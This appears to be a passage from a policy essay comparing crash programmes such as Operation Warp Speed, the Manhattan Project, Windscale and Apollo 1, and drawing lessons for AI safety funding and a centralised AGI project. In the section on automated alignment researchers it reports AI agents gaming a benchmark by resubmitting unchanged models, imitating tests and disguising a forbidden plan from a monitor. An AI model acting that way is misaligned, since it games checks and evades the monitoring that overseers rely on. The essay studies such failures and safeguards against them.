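Pursuing several approaches in parallel was sensible, but the six routes weren't fully independent. All of them trained the immune system to recognise the same spike protein on the virus's surface. If that had been a poor target, the whole portfolio would probably have failed. Earlier research on related coronaviruses had given good reason to choose it.

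Vaccine developers normally finish one stage before paying for the next, which limits their losses if the vaccine fails. To save time, companies in Operation Warp Speed combined or overlapped trial phases and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. They still ran large final trials, with about 30,000 volunteers for Moderna's vaccine and 44,000 for Pfizer's. Regulators authorised both after about two months of follow-up, when each appeared to be about 95% effective.

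Manufacturing early is a gamble. Suppose that the doses cost C, the vaccine has a chance p of working, early production saves m months, and having the vaccine a month sooner is worth V. Early production is worthwhile if:

p × m × V > (1 − p) × C

For example, a gamble on $1.5 billion of doses, with an even chance of success and a saving of three months if it succeeds, would be worth taking if each month saved were worth more than $500 million. Slaoui told Science (2021) that the pandemic was costing the American economy $23 billion a day. That would be about two-fifths of GDP over a year, which is far too much for lost output alone, but even a hundredth of his figure is almost $7 billion a month. A company deciding alone might still refuse the gamble, because it would bear the whole loss while most of the gain went to the public.

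### Pfizer's contract and Moderna's

The government reduced this risk quite differently for Pfizer and Moderna. The contract terms below come from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), and the development figure comes from Valverde's *How Pfizer's and Moderna's COVID-19 vaccines are tied to Operation Warp Speed* (2020).

| | Pfizer/BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money for development | None | Up to $955 million |
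| First order | 100 million doses, July 2020 | 100 million doses, August 2020 |
| Price per dose | $19.50 | $12.25, plus $3 for authorisation by 31 January 2021 |
| When the government paid | On delivery, after authorisation | As the company reached milestones |
| Federal officials inside the factories | No | Yes |
| Right to have another firm make the vaccine | No | Yes, if Moderna stopped making it or went bankrupt, for example |
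| Date authorised | 11 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 |

Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he refused development money to spare his scientists bureaucracy and keep the company out of politics. By his account, Pfizer had risked at least $1.5 billion of its own money. Pfizer could afford that risk because it had annual sales of about $50 billion, whereas Moderna had never sold a product.

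Moderna's lower price per dose excluded the government's development funding. By April 2021 the government had ordered 300 million doses from the company, the later ones at $16.50 each. Adding the full $955 million in development funding brings the average to about $19.30, almost exactly what Pfizer charged for its first order. The main difference was that taxpayers would have borne much of the loss if Moderna's vaccine had failed, whereas Pfizer would have borne its own.

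The government was the only American buyer, and the Congressional Research Service (2020) confirmed that the government would own all the doses and supply them free of charge. But their use depended on millions of people accepting an injection and on state and local health services giving it.

### Late doses

The administration's goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. GAO found that companies had released 63.7 million by the end of that month. At the launch in May 2020, Slaoui promised "a few hundred million" by the end of the year, which the trade publication BioCentury judged too optimistic by an order of magnitude. Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* quotes an article from that summer in which he aimed more cautiously for 300 million in the first half of 2021. The companies met that target in the spring.

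Slaoui said manufacturing had been the hardest part. There were too few suitable factories and trained staff, and materials that normally arrived within a week took four to twelve weeks. The government used the Defense Production Act on 18 supply contracts. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, and the State Department helped foreign technicians get visas faster.

Even the available doses reached people slowly at first. When Slaoui spoke to *Science* in January 2021, states had received 41 million doses but had administered only about half. He blamed overwhelmed local health systems, which were outside Warp Speed's responsibility, but still said "we're failing, because the objective is to immunize". By 27 March health workers had given about 148 million of the 181 million doses delivered.

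GAO counted about $13 billion in federal commitments for Warp Speed by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. The later figure is just below the rough floor of 0.1% of GDP for a mobilisation, so Warp Speed is a borderline case on spending, though it clearly had public direction, a single mission and urgency. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts Warp Speed's purchase orders at $29.2 billion in total.

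### What would have happened anyway

*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 essay, argues that the vaccine platforms already existed and that Warp Speed's decisive contribution was organisational. In its account, the government funded factories early, coordinated its agencies and guaranteed demand, so that steps that normally happen in sequence could happen together.

The argument that the vaccines depended on Warp Speed is convincing for Moderna, which had no comparable source of money for a 30,000-person trial and a national supply. It is less convincing for Pfizer and BioNTech, which began human trials before Warp Speed was announced. BioNTech also received €375 million from the German government, and Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the United States did. An effective vaccine would therefore probably have existed by about the end of 2020 without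 Warp Speed.

But a purchase guarantee can change what a company does even if the government pays nothing in advance. According to the Department of Defense, Pfizer began making its first 100 million doses for the government while trials were still under way. Bourla might have approved early production anyway, since other governments were also placing orders, but a $1.95 billion order must have made the decision easier.

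Warp Speed probably gave Americans a second vaccine at almost the same time as the first, and many more doses in early 2021. Some of those doses would otherwise have gone to other countries, because a priority order only moves a buyer up the queue. The world as a whole gained only where the money increased production. The programme also funded other types of vaccine in case mRNA failed, which was valuable in mid-2020 even though the backup turned out not to be needed.

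Operation Warp Speed drew on decades of earlier public research. DARPA had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop mRNA, and government scientists helped design the company's Covid vaccine. Warp Speed is therefore good evidence that a government can rush a nearly finished technology into mass production, but weak evidence that it can rush the underlying science.

### The swine flu that never spread

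In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and injections began in October.

By December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, but the flu had not spread. Doctors were reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness in which the immune system attacks the nerves, in vaccinated people. The government suspended the campaign that month and never resumed it. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, by David Sencer and Donald Millar, two officials who had led the effort, argues that the benefit of vaccination would have far outweighed this small risk if the virus had been circulating.

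*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* reports that the 1976 flu vaccine made the syndrome 7.6 times as likely, adding about ten cases per million vaccinations. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives the same rate and says over 45 million people were vaccinated, which implies about 450 extra cases. Research on later flu vaccines has found either no link or about one extra case per million vaccinations.

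Even a very large trial would probably have missed the danger, because at the 1976 rate vaccinating 15,000 people would cause only 0.15 extra cases on average. A government that vaccinates tens of millions therefore has to keep looking for harm after the trials end. In April 2021 American regulators recommended pausing use of Janssen's Covid vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot. They lifted the pause ten days later. Covid was killing hundreds of Americans a day at the time, so the balance of risks was quite different from 1976.

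A rough calculation shows how the balance between the vaccine's benefits and harms depends on the threat. Between 3% and 10% of patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome die, so the 1976 vaccine would have killed at most one person per million. Suppose a fairly mild pandemic would kill 100 people per million and the vaccine would save half of them. Vaccination then saves more lives than it takes if the chance of a pandemic is above 2%. A chance that high was easy to believe in March 1976 but much harder to believe after ten months without an epidemic.

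Ford's advisers could have reduced the risk by separating the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to administer it. Making it in the spring was an inexpensive precaution, but they could have stored it until the virus reappeared. The drawback of waiting is that a flu epidemic can cross the country in less than the ten weeks or so it took to vaccinate 40 million people. The campaign met its technical goal but failed because people didn't need the vaccine.

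### Paying for protection between emergencies

Before Covid, Slaoui had tried to get funding to develop vaccines before a pandemic began. GSK bought a disused factory in Maryland and offered to have its staff develop vaccines there against likely pandemic diseases, one after another. The company asked others to cover the running costs, which Slaoui put at $300–500 million a year. The US government and an international vaccine fund that GSK had helped to set up both declined, and the plan went no further.

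In January 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former American officials and politicians, proposed an Apollo Program for Biodefense. It asked for $10 billion a year for ten years to end the era of pandemic threats by 2030. The money would have gone to 15 technological priorities, including vaccines for whole families of viruses, rapid tests, protective equipment and cleaner air in buildings. That list is too broad for the focus the name implies. The annual cost would also have been less than half the 0.1% floor.

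That September, the Biden administration adopted much of the idea and proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years, but Congress never provided the money. The largest piece that went ahead was Project NextGen, a $5 billion programme for better Covid vaccines and treatments, paid for with funds left over from the earlier response.

*Maintaining Warp Speed* identifies three weaknesses in the original programme: it was time-limited, reactive and specific to Covid. Once the first vaccines worked, officials turned from research to buying and distributing doses. That made sense for a single mission, but protecting against future diseases is a continuing task.

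Support for the technology then weakened. In May 2025 the health department cancelled funding for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, for which it had awarded $766 million. In August it said it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect well against respiratory infections. Many vaccine researchers replied that this ignored the vaccines' protection against severe illness and death. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, warn that closer scrutiny of RNA vaccine funding could threaten decades of progress.

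Donald Trump was president both when Warp Speed began and when Kennedy cancelled the mRNA projects, so a change of party can't explain the reversal. The emergency had passed, and vaccine mandates had made the subject divisive. Protective programmes can last longer if Congress commits money early. In 2004, after the anthrax attacks, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy treatments and vaccines against biological and other weapons, so companies could invest knowing that the money already existed.

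### Proposals for AI safety

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) describes an early proposal of this kind for AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank, argued that AI was advancing too fast for normal government processes. He cited forecasts that a system able to match a typical college-educated person on most tasks would arrive in 2026.

Later proposals are less centralised. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a public centre to fund research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), control (limiting the harm if they don't) and security. It predicts that industry would also benefit, because customers prefer reliable products and a serious accident could set AI back as Three Mile Island did nuclear power. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation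 Warp Speed for AI* dismisses a new Manhattan Project as unfeasible and proposes that the government help private developers protect their work from spies.

Two recent proposals respond to the increasing automation of AI research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" this research through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) followed in August with 23 recommendations, including developing joint guidelines with China and preparing ways to verify agreements. The recommendations prepare for a policy and do not set a single mission.

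The newest proposal is from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing in Townhall after AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September. He wants developers to spend at least 75% of their computing power on serving users, which would leave less for building successor models. He also wants the Genesis Mission to cure cancer before President Trump's term ends. The limit on computing power might slow a dangerous kind of research, but setting a deadline for curing cancer repeats the mistakes of earlier programmes. Cancer is many diseases, and trials of a single drug often take longer than the time left in the president's term.

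The table applies the tests of readiness, goal and customer to these programmes and to three kinds of AI safety work. The entries are the author's judgements.

| Programme | Is the science ready? | Can an outsider check success? | Who has to use the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid vaccines | Yes | Yes, by trials | The public |
| 1976 swine flu vaccine | Yes | Yes, by trials | The public, if the flu spreads |
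| Apollo Program for Biodefense | In part | For single technologies | Health services, builders, the public |
| Protecting AI models from theft | Mostly | Yes, by staged attacks | AI developers |
| Reducing known faults in AI models | Mostly | In part, by standard tests | AI developers |
| Keeping AI more capable than people under control | No | No | Developers in every country |

No government funds AI safety on the scale of a mobilisation. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched one of the larger public efforts, an international fund for alignment research that started with £15 million.

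### Automated researchers and known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could take over some of this work. Two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 model powered the agents. The tests covered ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and helping with harmful requests when tricked into it (a jailbreak).

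For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings on a forum and a leaderboard.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed:

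share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined the results of three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. A method scored zero if it brought no improvement on one or more of the tests. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

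The agents' leading methods reduced all ten faults but did not eliminate them. The reductions held on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In two follow-up experiments on sycophancy, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults that the researchers had tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer test, teams of agents that started from a human idea did no better than teams that chose their own direction.

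These faults can therefore be approached in many ways, and the agents seem to have replaced some of the insight needed with laborious trial and error. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a 48-hour search by five agents would cost about $960, plus the hire of chips. Excluding chips, a billion dollars would buy about a million such searches. Nobody has a million well-defined faults to give the agents, so a government funding this work would run short of good tests long before it ran short of money.

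More searches might also produce much the same ideas. Of the methods agents proposed for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If that approach has a hidden flaw, a thousand teams could all miss it.

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. In others, agents built training data to imitate a test or disguised a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of these tricks became a reported method, but the count includes only what the monitor caught, and these agents weren't trying very hard to hide.

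In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, against 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full safety training. This is an encouraging sign that today's AI can help make its successors safe. However, Sonnet had been working to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

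### Unforeseen failures

The main limitation, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that agents have nothing to improve if nobody has written a test for the fault. Some faults may first appear in the most advanced systems, or may have seemed too minor in weaker ones for anyone to measure. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to tests for dangerous capabilities and conclude that governments should limit the computing power used in training. Such a limit can reduce risks that nobody has identified, but it also restricts harmless systems.

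Vaccine developers had the virus's genetic sequence before they started, but AI safety researchers have no equivalent for a failure that no AI system has yet shown. Biodefence researchers prepare for unknown diseases by studying a few viruses from each dangerous family, which gives them a head start when a related virus appears. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, in which researchers predict the next model's faults from those of earlier models and quickly turn a few examples of a new fault into a full test. Both would be good uses of public money. But a rapid response works only if people can still respond after the first serious failure, and those most worried about advanced AI doubt that they could.

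### When safety research improves the product

Safety research can also make AI more capable. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* argues that this is a benefit, because alignment techniques often improve a system's performance and so give careful developers a competitive advantage. If so, companies would adopt these techniques without a regulator forcing them to, which would solve much of the customer problem.

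The same fact worries people who think AI is already advancing too quickly. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions. The method then helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT, which brought more money and competitors into the field. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study raise a similar concern, because a system that searches for better safety scores could search for better scores in programming or biology if someone changed the tests.

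Some AI safety research also makes AI more useful. A method that makes AI slightly more useful and much safer is still worthwhile, and developers were going to look for more useful methods anyway. But this side effect is a reason for governments to first fund work that adds relatively little to what a system can do, such as protecting models from theft, looking for hidden faults and monitoring AI agents. This work also does little to make a product more attractive, so companies are likely to spend too little on it without public money or a legal requirement.

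## Safety inside programmes that are in a hurry

A government can pay for safety work that companies neglect, though it may neglect that work too if it has a deadline. State direction has advantages for safety. A public project has no product to sell, so it doesn't lose customers by waiting. Its leaders can halt the whole effort at once, whereas no company can halt its competitors. They can also afford expensive precautions. The Manhattan Project, for example, had planned to make its plutonium in Tennessee, but Groves moved the full-scale plants to Hanford, a thinly populated part of Washington State, partly because he feared an accident near Knoxville.

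Haste weakens these advantages. Once leaders have promised a result by a certain date, managers have to justify another month of tests but rarely the risk of going ahead without them. Secrecy shuts out the people most likely to spot a mistake. If the organisation that builds a technology also decides whether it is safe, the people judging the risk usually have careers that depend on its success.

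Making plutonium at Hanford, a remote site, protected Knoxville but exposed the people living downwind of Hanford. Fuel fresh from a reactor contains radioactive iodine, most of which decays within a few months. In the rush for plutonium, the operators processed fuel much sooner than that, and between 1944 and 1947 they released several hundred thousand curies of iodine into the air (a curie is a unit of radioactivity). The government kept the releases secret until it declassified the records in 1986, so people living downwind could not protect themselves.

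### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how a bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so if each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the burning might spread around the world.

Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, calculated that an atomic bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the air. Oppenheimer meanwhile travelled from California to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the risk. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the two men wanted experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. But when the project exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

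The calculation compares two rates. Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it as X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, using a ratio that they called the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

As long as the ratio stays above 1, the reaction dies out. The ratio fell as the temperature rose but never reached 1, even though the three men assumed that nitrogen fuses more easily than it does. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the reaction, and the results supported their conclusion. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why anyone wanted the data.

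The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but everyone who checked this before Trinity belonged to the project. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces a 1991 interview in which Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations, or Konopinski's better ones. Compton apparently went on worrying. According to the writer Pearl Buck, he told her in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance at all.

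Compton might not have heard about the problem if someone other than Oppenheimer had been in charge. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* cites a 1982 interview in which Bethe said that in Oppenheimer's place he wouldn't have bothered going to Michigan. Telling the head of government is also not much of a safeguard on its own. In Germany, a similar worry about runaway fission reached Hitler. By the account of his armaments minister, Albert Speer, Hitler disliked the idea but also joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

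Ord credits the Americans with taking the danger seriously, but points out that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside review than their calculation did. They also wanted the bomb to work, which made them vulnerable to motivated reasoning. Ord suggests that, even under secrecy, one group could have built the best possible case against going ahead and a separate team could have analysed the problem from scratch.

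A second team is valuable because even a careful calculation may be wrong. Suppose that a calculation puts the risk of disaster at r, that there is a chance e of a serious error in it, and that the risk is s if there is one. The overall risk is then:

(1 − e) × r + e × s

As an illustration, if r is one in three million, e is 1% and s is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in 97,000, roughly thirty times the calculated risk. Nearly all of the overall risk comes from the possibility of error, so refining r further would hardly change it.

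### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers expected a yield equal to 6 million tons of TNT and thought it would fall between 4 and 8 million. The actual yield was 15 million tons, two and a half times what they expected. Ord gives the prediction as 5 million, which would make the yield three times the prediction.

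The designers at Los Alamos counted on energy from the lithium-6 in the fuel and treated the lithium-7 as inert, but fast neutrons break lithium-7 apart and produce more fuel for fusion. By Ord's account, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout reached inhabited islands, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap. It also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September.

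Ord uses this mistake to question the wartime check on atmospheric ignition, since American weapons scientists made it in 1954, with more time and knowledge than the wartime physicists had. But the wartime physicists exaggerated the reaction they feared and still found that it would die out, whereas the Castle Bravo calculation left a reaction out. Pessimistic assumptions protect against getting a number wrong, but not against overlooking a process altogether. A review by a fresh team is more useful against such omissions than a wider safety margin.

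### Windscale

Britain's first large reactors, at Windscale on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for its bombs. Neutrons displace atoms in a reactor's graphite, storing energy that can later escape suddenly as heat. To prevent this, the operators occasionally warmed the core to release the energy in a controlled way. During one of these operations in October 1957, they thought the release had stalled and heated the core again. On 10 October they found the fuel was on fire. They put it out the next day with water, knowing that this might cause an explosion.

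The operators were under heavy pressure to produce bomb material. The government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could stop it, and hoped that having one would persuade the Americans to share nuclear secrets again. Engineers had trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans to get more plutonium, loaded the reactor with materials to make tritium for weapons, and let it run longer between the heating operations that released stored energy. The temperature gauges were in the right places for normal running but not for these operations, so the staff couldn't tell how hot the hottest part of the core was.

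Production pressure removed margins that would have made a mistake less dangerous, but it doesn't explain everything. Nobody understood the stored energy very well, and an unhurried operator might have made the same mistake. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on expensive filters when the chimneys were already under construction. People at the site called the filters Cockcroft's follies, but they caught much of the radioactive dust.

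The 1957 Windscale fire released roughly 20,000 curies of radioactive iodine by early estimates, and the authorities poured away milk from some 500 square kilometres of farmland. A later study estimated that the radiation might eventually cause about 240 cancers. The Hanford site had released far more iodine in normal operation, so a programme without a famous accident may still have done a great deal of harm.

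William Penney, who led the design of Britain's bombs, chaired the inquiry and finished it within weeks. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full report secret because he feared it would damage his nuclear talks with Washington. The government's published account put much of the blame on the operators' judgement, and the public could not read Penney's report until 1988. Parliament created a nuclear inspectorate in 1959 but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale, from licensing.

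### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in a sealed capsule on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, so materials that usually burn slowly would burn fiercely. A fire started, probably from faulty wiring. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel.

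Four months before the Apollo 1 fire, Hilliard Paige, an executive at General Electric, warned NASA's spacecraft manager, Joseph Shea, in a letter about the danger of fire. But astronauts had flown in pure oxygen throughout the Mercury and Gemini programmes without a fire, and managers took this as evidence that they had the risk under control, although it showed only that nothing had ignited so far.

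The review board consisted mostly of NASA employees, but its report was harsh, and NASA published it within about ten weeks. Congress held its own hearings and set up a permanent safety panel to advise the agency. Engineers replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material, protected the wiring and added nitrogen to the cabin's air on the pad.

No American astronaut flew for nearly 21 months after the fire, yet NASA landed on the Moon in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline. The halt delayed the programme by less than that, because the lunar lander was already running late and uncrewed tests continued. It is still good evidence that an urgent programme can stop, make expensive changes and succeed. Three deaths in a very public programme had made it politically hard for NASA to do anything else, whereas Macmillan could keep most of Windscale's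 failings from the public.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

From 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made the country's nuclear weapons and ran its tests, including Castle Bravo. The *Lucky Dragon* had been outside the danger zone, but when news of the boat broke, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, suggested that it must have been well inside. Under a 1954 law, the AEC also became responsible for promoting commercial nuclear power while licensing reactors and keeping them safe.

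The conflict became hard to ignore as reactors grew larger. In the mid-1960s the AEC commissioned a new estimate of what a severe accident could do, disliked the results and withheld them until 1973. Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating core. At long public hearings that began in 1972, several AEC specialists testified that the agency's rules on emergency cooling were inadequate. The AEC tightened the rules the following year.

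Congress broke up the AEC in 1974. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated civilian reactors, and a separate agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons production. The split allows a rough test of what an outside regulator adds, because civilian plants now had one and weapons plants did not.

The weapons plants did badly. In June 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made plutonium parts for bombs, and the company running it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. The Department of Energy is still cleaning up Hanford. Congress had already created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to provide outside scrutiny of the weapons plants. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the weapons plants were older and did dirtier work, and much of the contamination dated from before the split.

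Separating regulation from promotion wasn't enough to make civilian nuclear power safe. In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in 1977, but the NRC hadn't made sure that other operators learned from it. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that some of the AEC's old promotional attitude survived at the NRC. The NRC had taken on AEC staff, who may have brought that attitude with them.

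### Naval reactors under Rickover

The US Navy's reactor programme is the best evidence that a hurried state project can be safe. It was a secret military programme, and Hyman Rickover ran both the Navy's part and the Atomic Energy Commission's. He began in the late 1940s, when nobody had built a reactor that could drive a ship. The submarine *Nautilus* went to sea in January 1955, and Rickover stayed in charge until 1982. By the Navy's account, its ships have accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

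Other state programmes had much worse records, so state control alone can't explain this one. In January 1961 a small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed all three men on duty after an operator pulled a control rod out too far by hand. That July a cooling pipe failed on the submarine *K-19*, which the Soviet Union had rushed into service to catch up with the Americans. Crew members had to improvise repairs in intense radiation, and eight died within weeks.

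Rickover's practices are a better explanation. He built a full-size version of the *Nautilus* reactor on land before the submarine went to sea, and then kept to one basic reactor type with generous safety margins. He interviewed officers personally and had crews train on working reactors. His representatives at shipyards and contractors' plants reported directly to him, so local managers couldn't filter out bad news, and captains wrote to him about their reactors' problems. Examiners went aboard regularly and could keep a poorly prepared crew from operating. His office was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so it had to deal with any defects itself.

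The programme judged its own work, but the AEC's committee of outside reactor experts also reviewed the designs. Rickover had a strong incentive to avoid accidents, because one bad one might have led ports everywhere to turn nuclear ships away. He introduced most of these practices together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

A submarine can be lost even when its reactor works as designed. The *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe burst. Its reactor seems to have shut down automatically, as intended, which left the submarine without the power to reach the surface. The Navy then applied much stricter controls to the rest of the hull and piping, and Rickover's office changed the procedure for restarting a reactor at sea.

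AGI developers could copy the training and the direct reporting, but other parts of the Navy's method depend on the technology. The Navy built many similar reactors and changed them gradually, so experience with one applied to the next. A full-size reactor on land was also a good guide to how the same design would behave at sea. AI developers change their systems much faster, and a test version of a very capable AI system might be as dangerous as the finished one.

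### Seven safety features for an AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes protections for the US government to adopt if it takes AGI development under its direct control. The proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start such a project, and announces four priorities but sets out only three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to make AI do what people intend, stay able to abandon a rapid pursuit of AGI, and plan from the start for what happens once AGI exists.

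The table compares the seven features with the failures described above and with the mistaken fear of a German bomb. The last two columns are the author's judgements.

| Feature | Past failure that it addresses | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating information | Warnings before Apollo 1, specialists' doubts at the AEC | Partly, as NASA's managers had the warning and accepted the risk |
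| Pause protocols | The second heating at Windscale, the oxygen test on Apollo 1 | Probably, if someone had first had to show that each was safe |
| A board with binding authority | The AEC's double role, the lack of an outside regulator at Windscale | Probably |
| Audit and risk monitoring | The unreviewed ignition calculation, the Castle Bravo prediction | Yes for the first, and for the second only if a new team had considered lithium-7 |
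| A geopolitics division | The mistaken fear of a German bomb | Only with better intelligence |
| A verification project | None of the accidents directly | It might have eased the rush behind Windscale by making a test ban easier to agree |
| A plan for automated research | None | No historical equivalent |

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders regularly, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. The reporting thresholds would be well below those that required a halt. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, the system cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

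Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take their case to a panel, as they can at the NRC, where three people review technical objections and a representative can speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous. This goes further than most dissent channels, which only pass an objection on to managers. When Shea received Paige's letter, he could simply decide that the risk was acceptable. A panel would at least have made him defend that decision to people outside his chain of command.

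Any worried employee could also stop a training run through a single designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A written justification would be due within an hour, and the halt would need more senior approval the longer it lasted. The procedure is partly based on Toyota's assembly line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production.

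One objection is that a saboteur could misuse the power to stop a run. Suppose the project employs 2,000 people and each has a 1% chance a year of stopping a run without good reason. That would mean about 20 needless halts a year, and if managers overruled each within an hour, the project would lose at most about 20 hours. This delay seems small compared with the possible benefit, and a determined saboteur could do more damage in other ways.

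Longer delays would come from fixed checkpoints, at which the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The checkpoints would fall before training a model, after the main training, before using the model inside the project and before giving it any new access. The burden of proof would then be on those who wanted to proceed, unlike on Apollo, where past flights had made pure oxygen seem acceptable.

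The board would judge these cases, and a supermajority would have to approve each step. Hastings-Woodhouse considered the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a model, but the Department of Energy can reject that board's recommendations. An act of Congress would give the proposed board binding power, more like the NRC's. It would decide only whether a step was technically safe, leaving diplomacy and strategy to others.

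Independence is harder to secure than legal authority. The President also appointed the AEC's commissioners, with the Senate's approval, but that didn't prevent its conflict of interest. The NRC differed in having no reactors of its own to promote. An AGI board would need the same separation, but a project that had recruited most of the country's leading AI developers would leave few qualified outsiders to serve on it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from government testing bodies and independent research groups such as METR, which evaluates AI models.

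Below the board, one team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods and another would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. A 1983 report by the National Research Council warned that mixing risk assessment with decisions about risk can distort both, but it did not recommend separate staff. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separate staff because the stakes are higher and fear of a rival could bias the estimates. Ord proposes a second team of physicists for much the same reasons.

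The geopolitics division would follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises, including the theft of a model, a threat of war or an attempted coup by people inside the project. It would be separate from the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The verification project would look for ways to check that countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace in a data centre, so the chips might need built-in monitoring. Since this research is less sensitive than AGI, rivals could share it, much as American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions in 1988.

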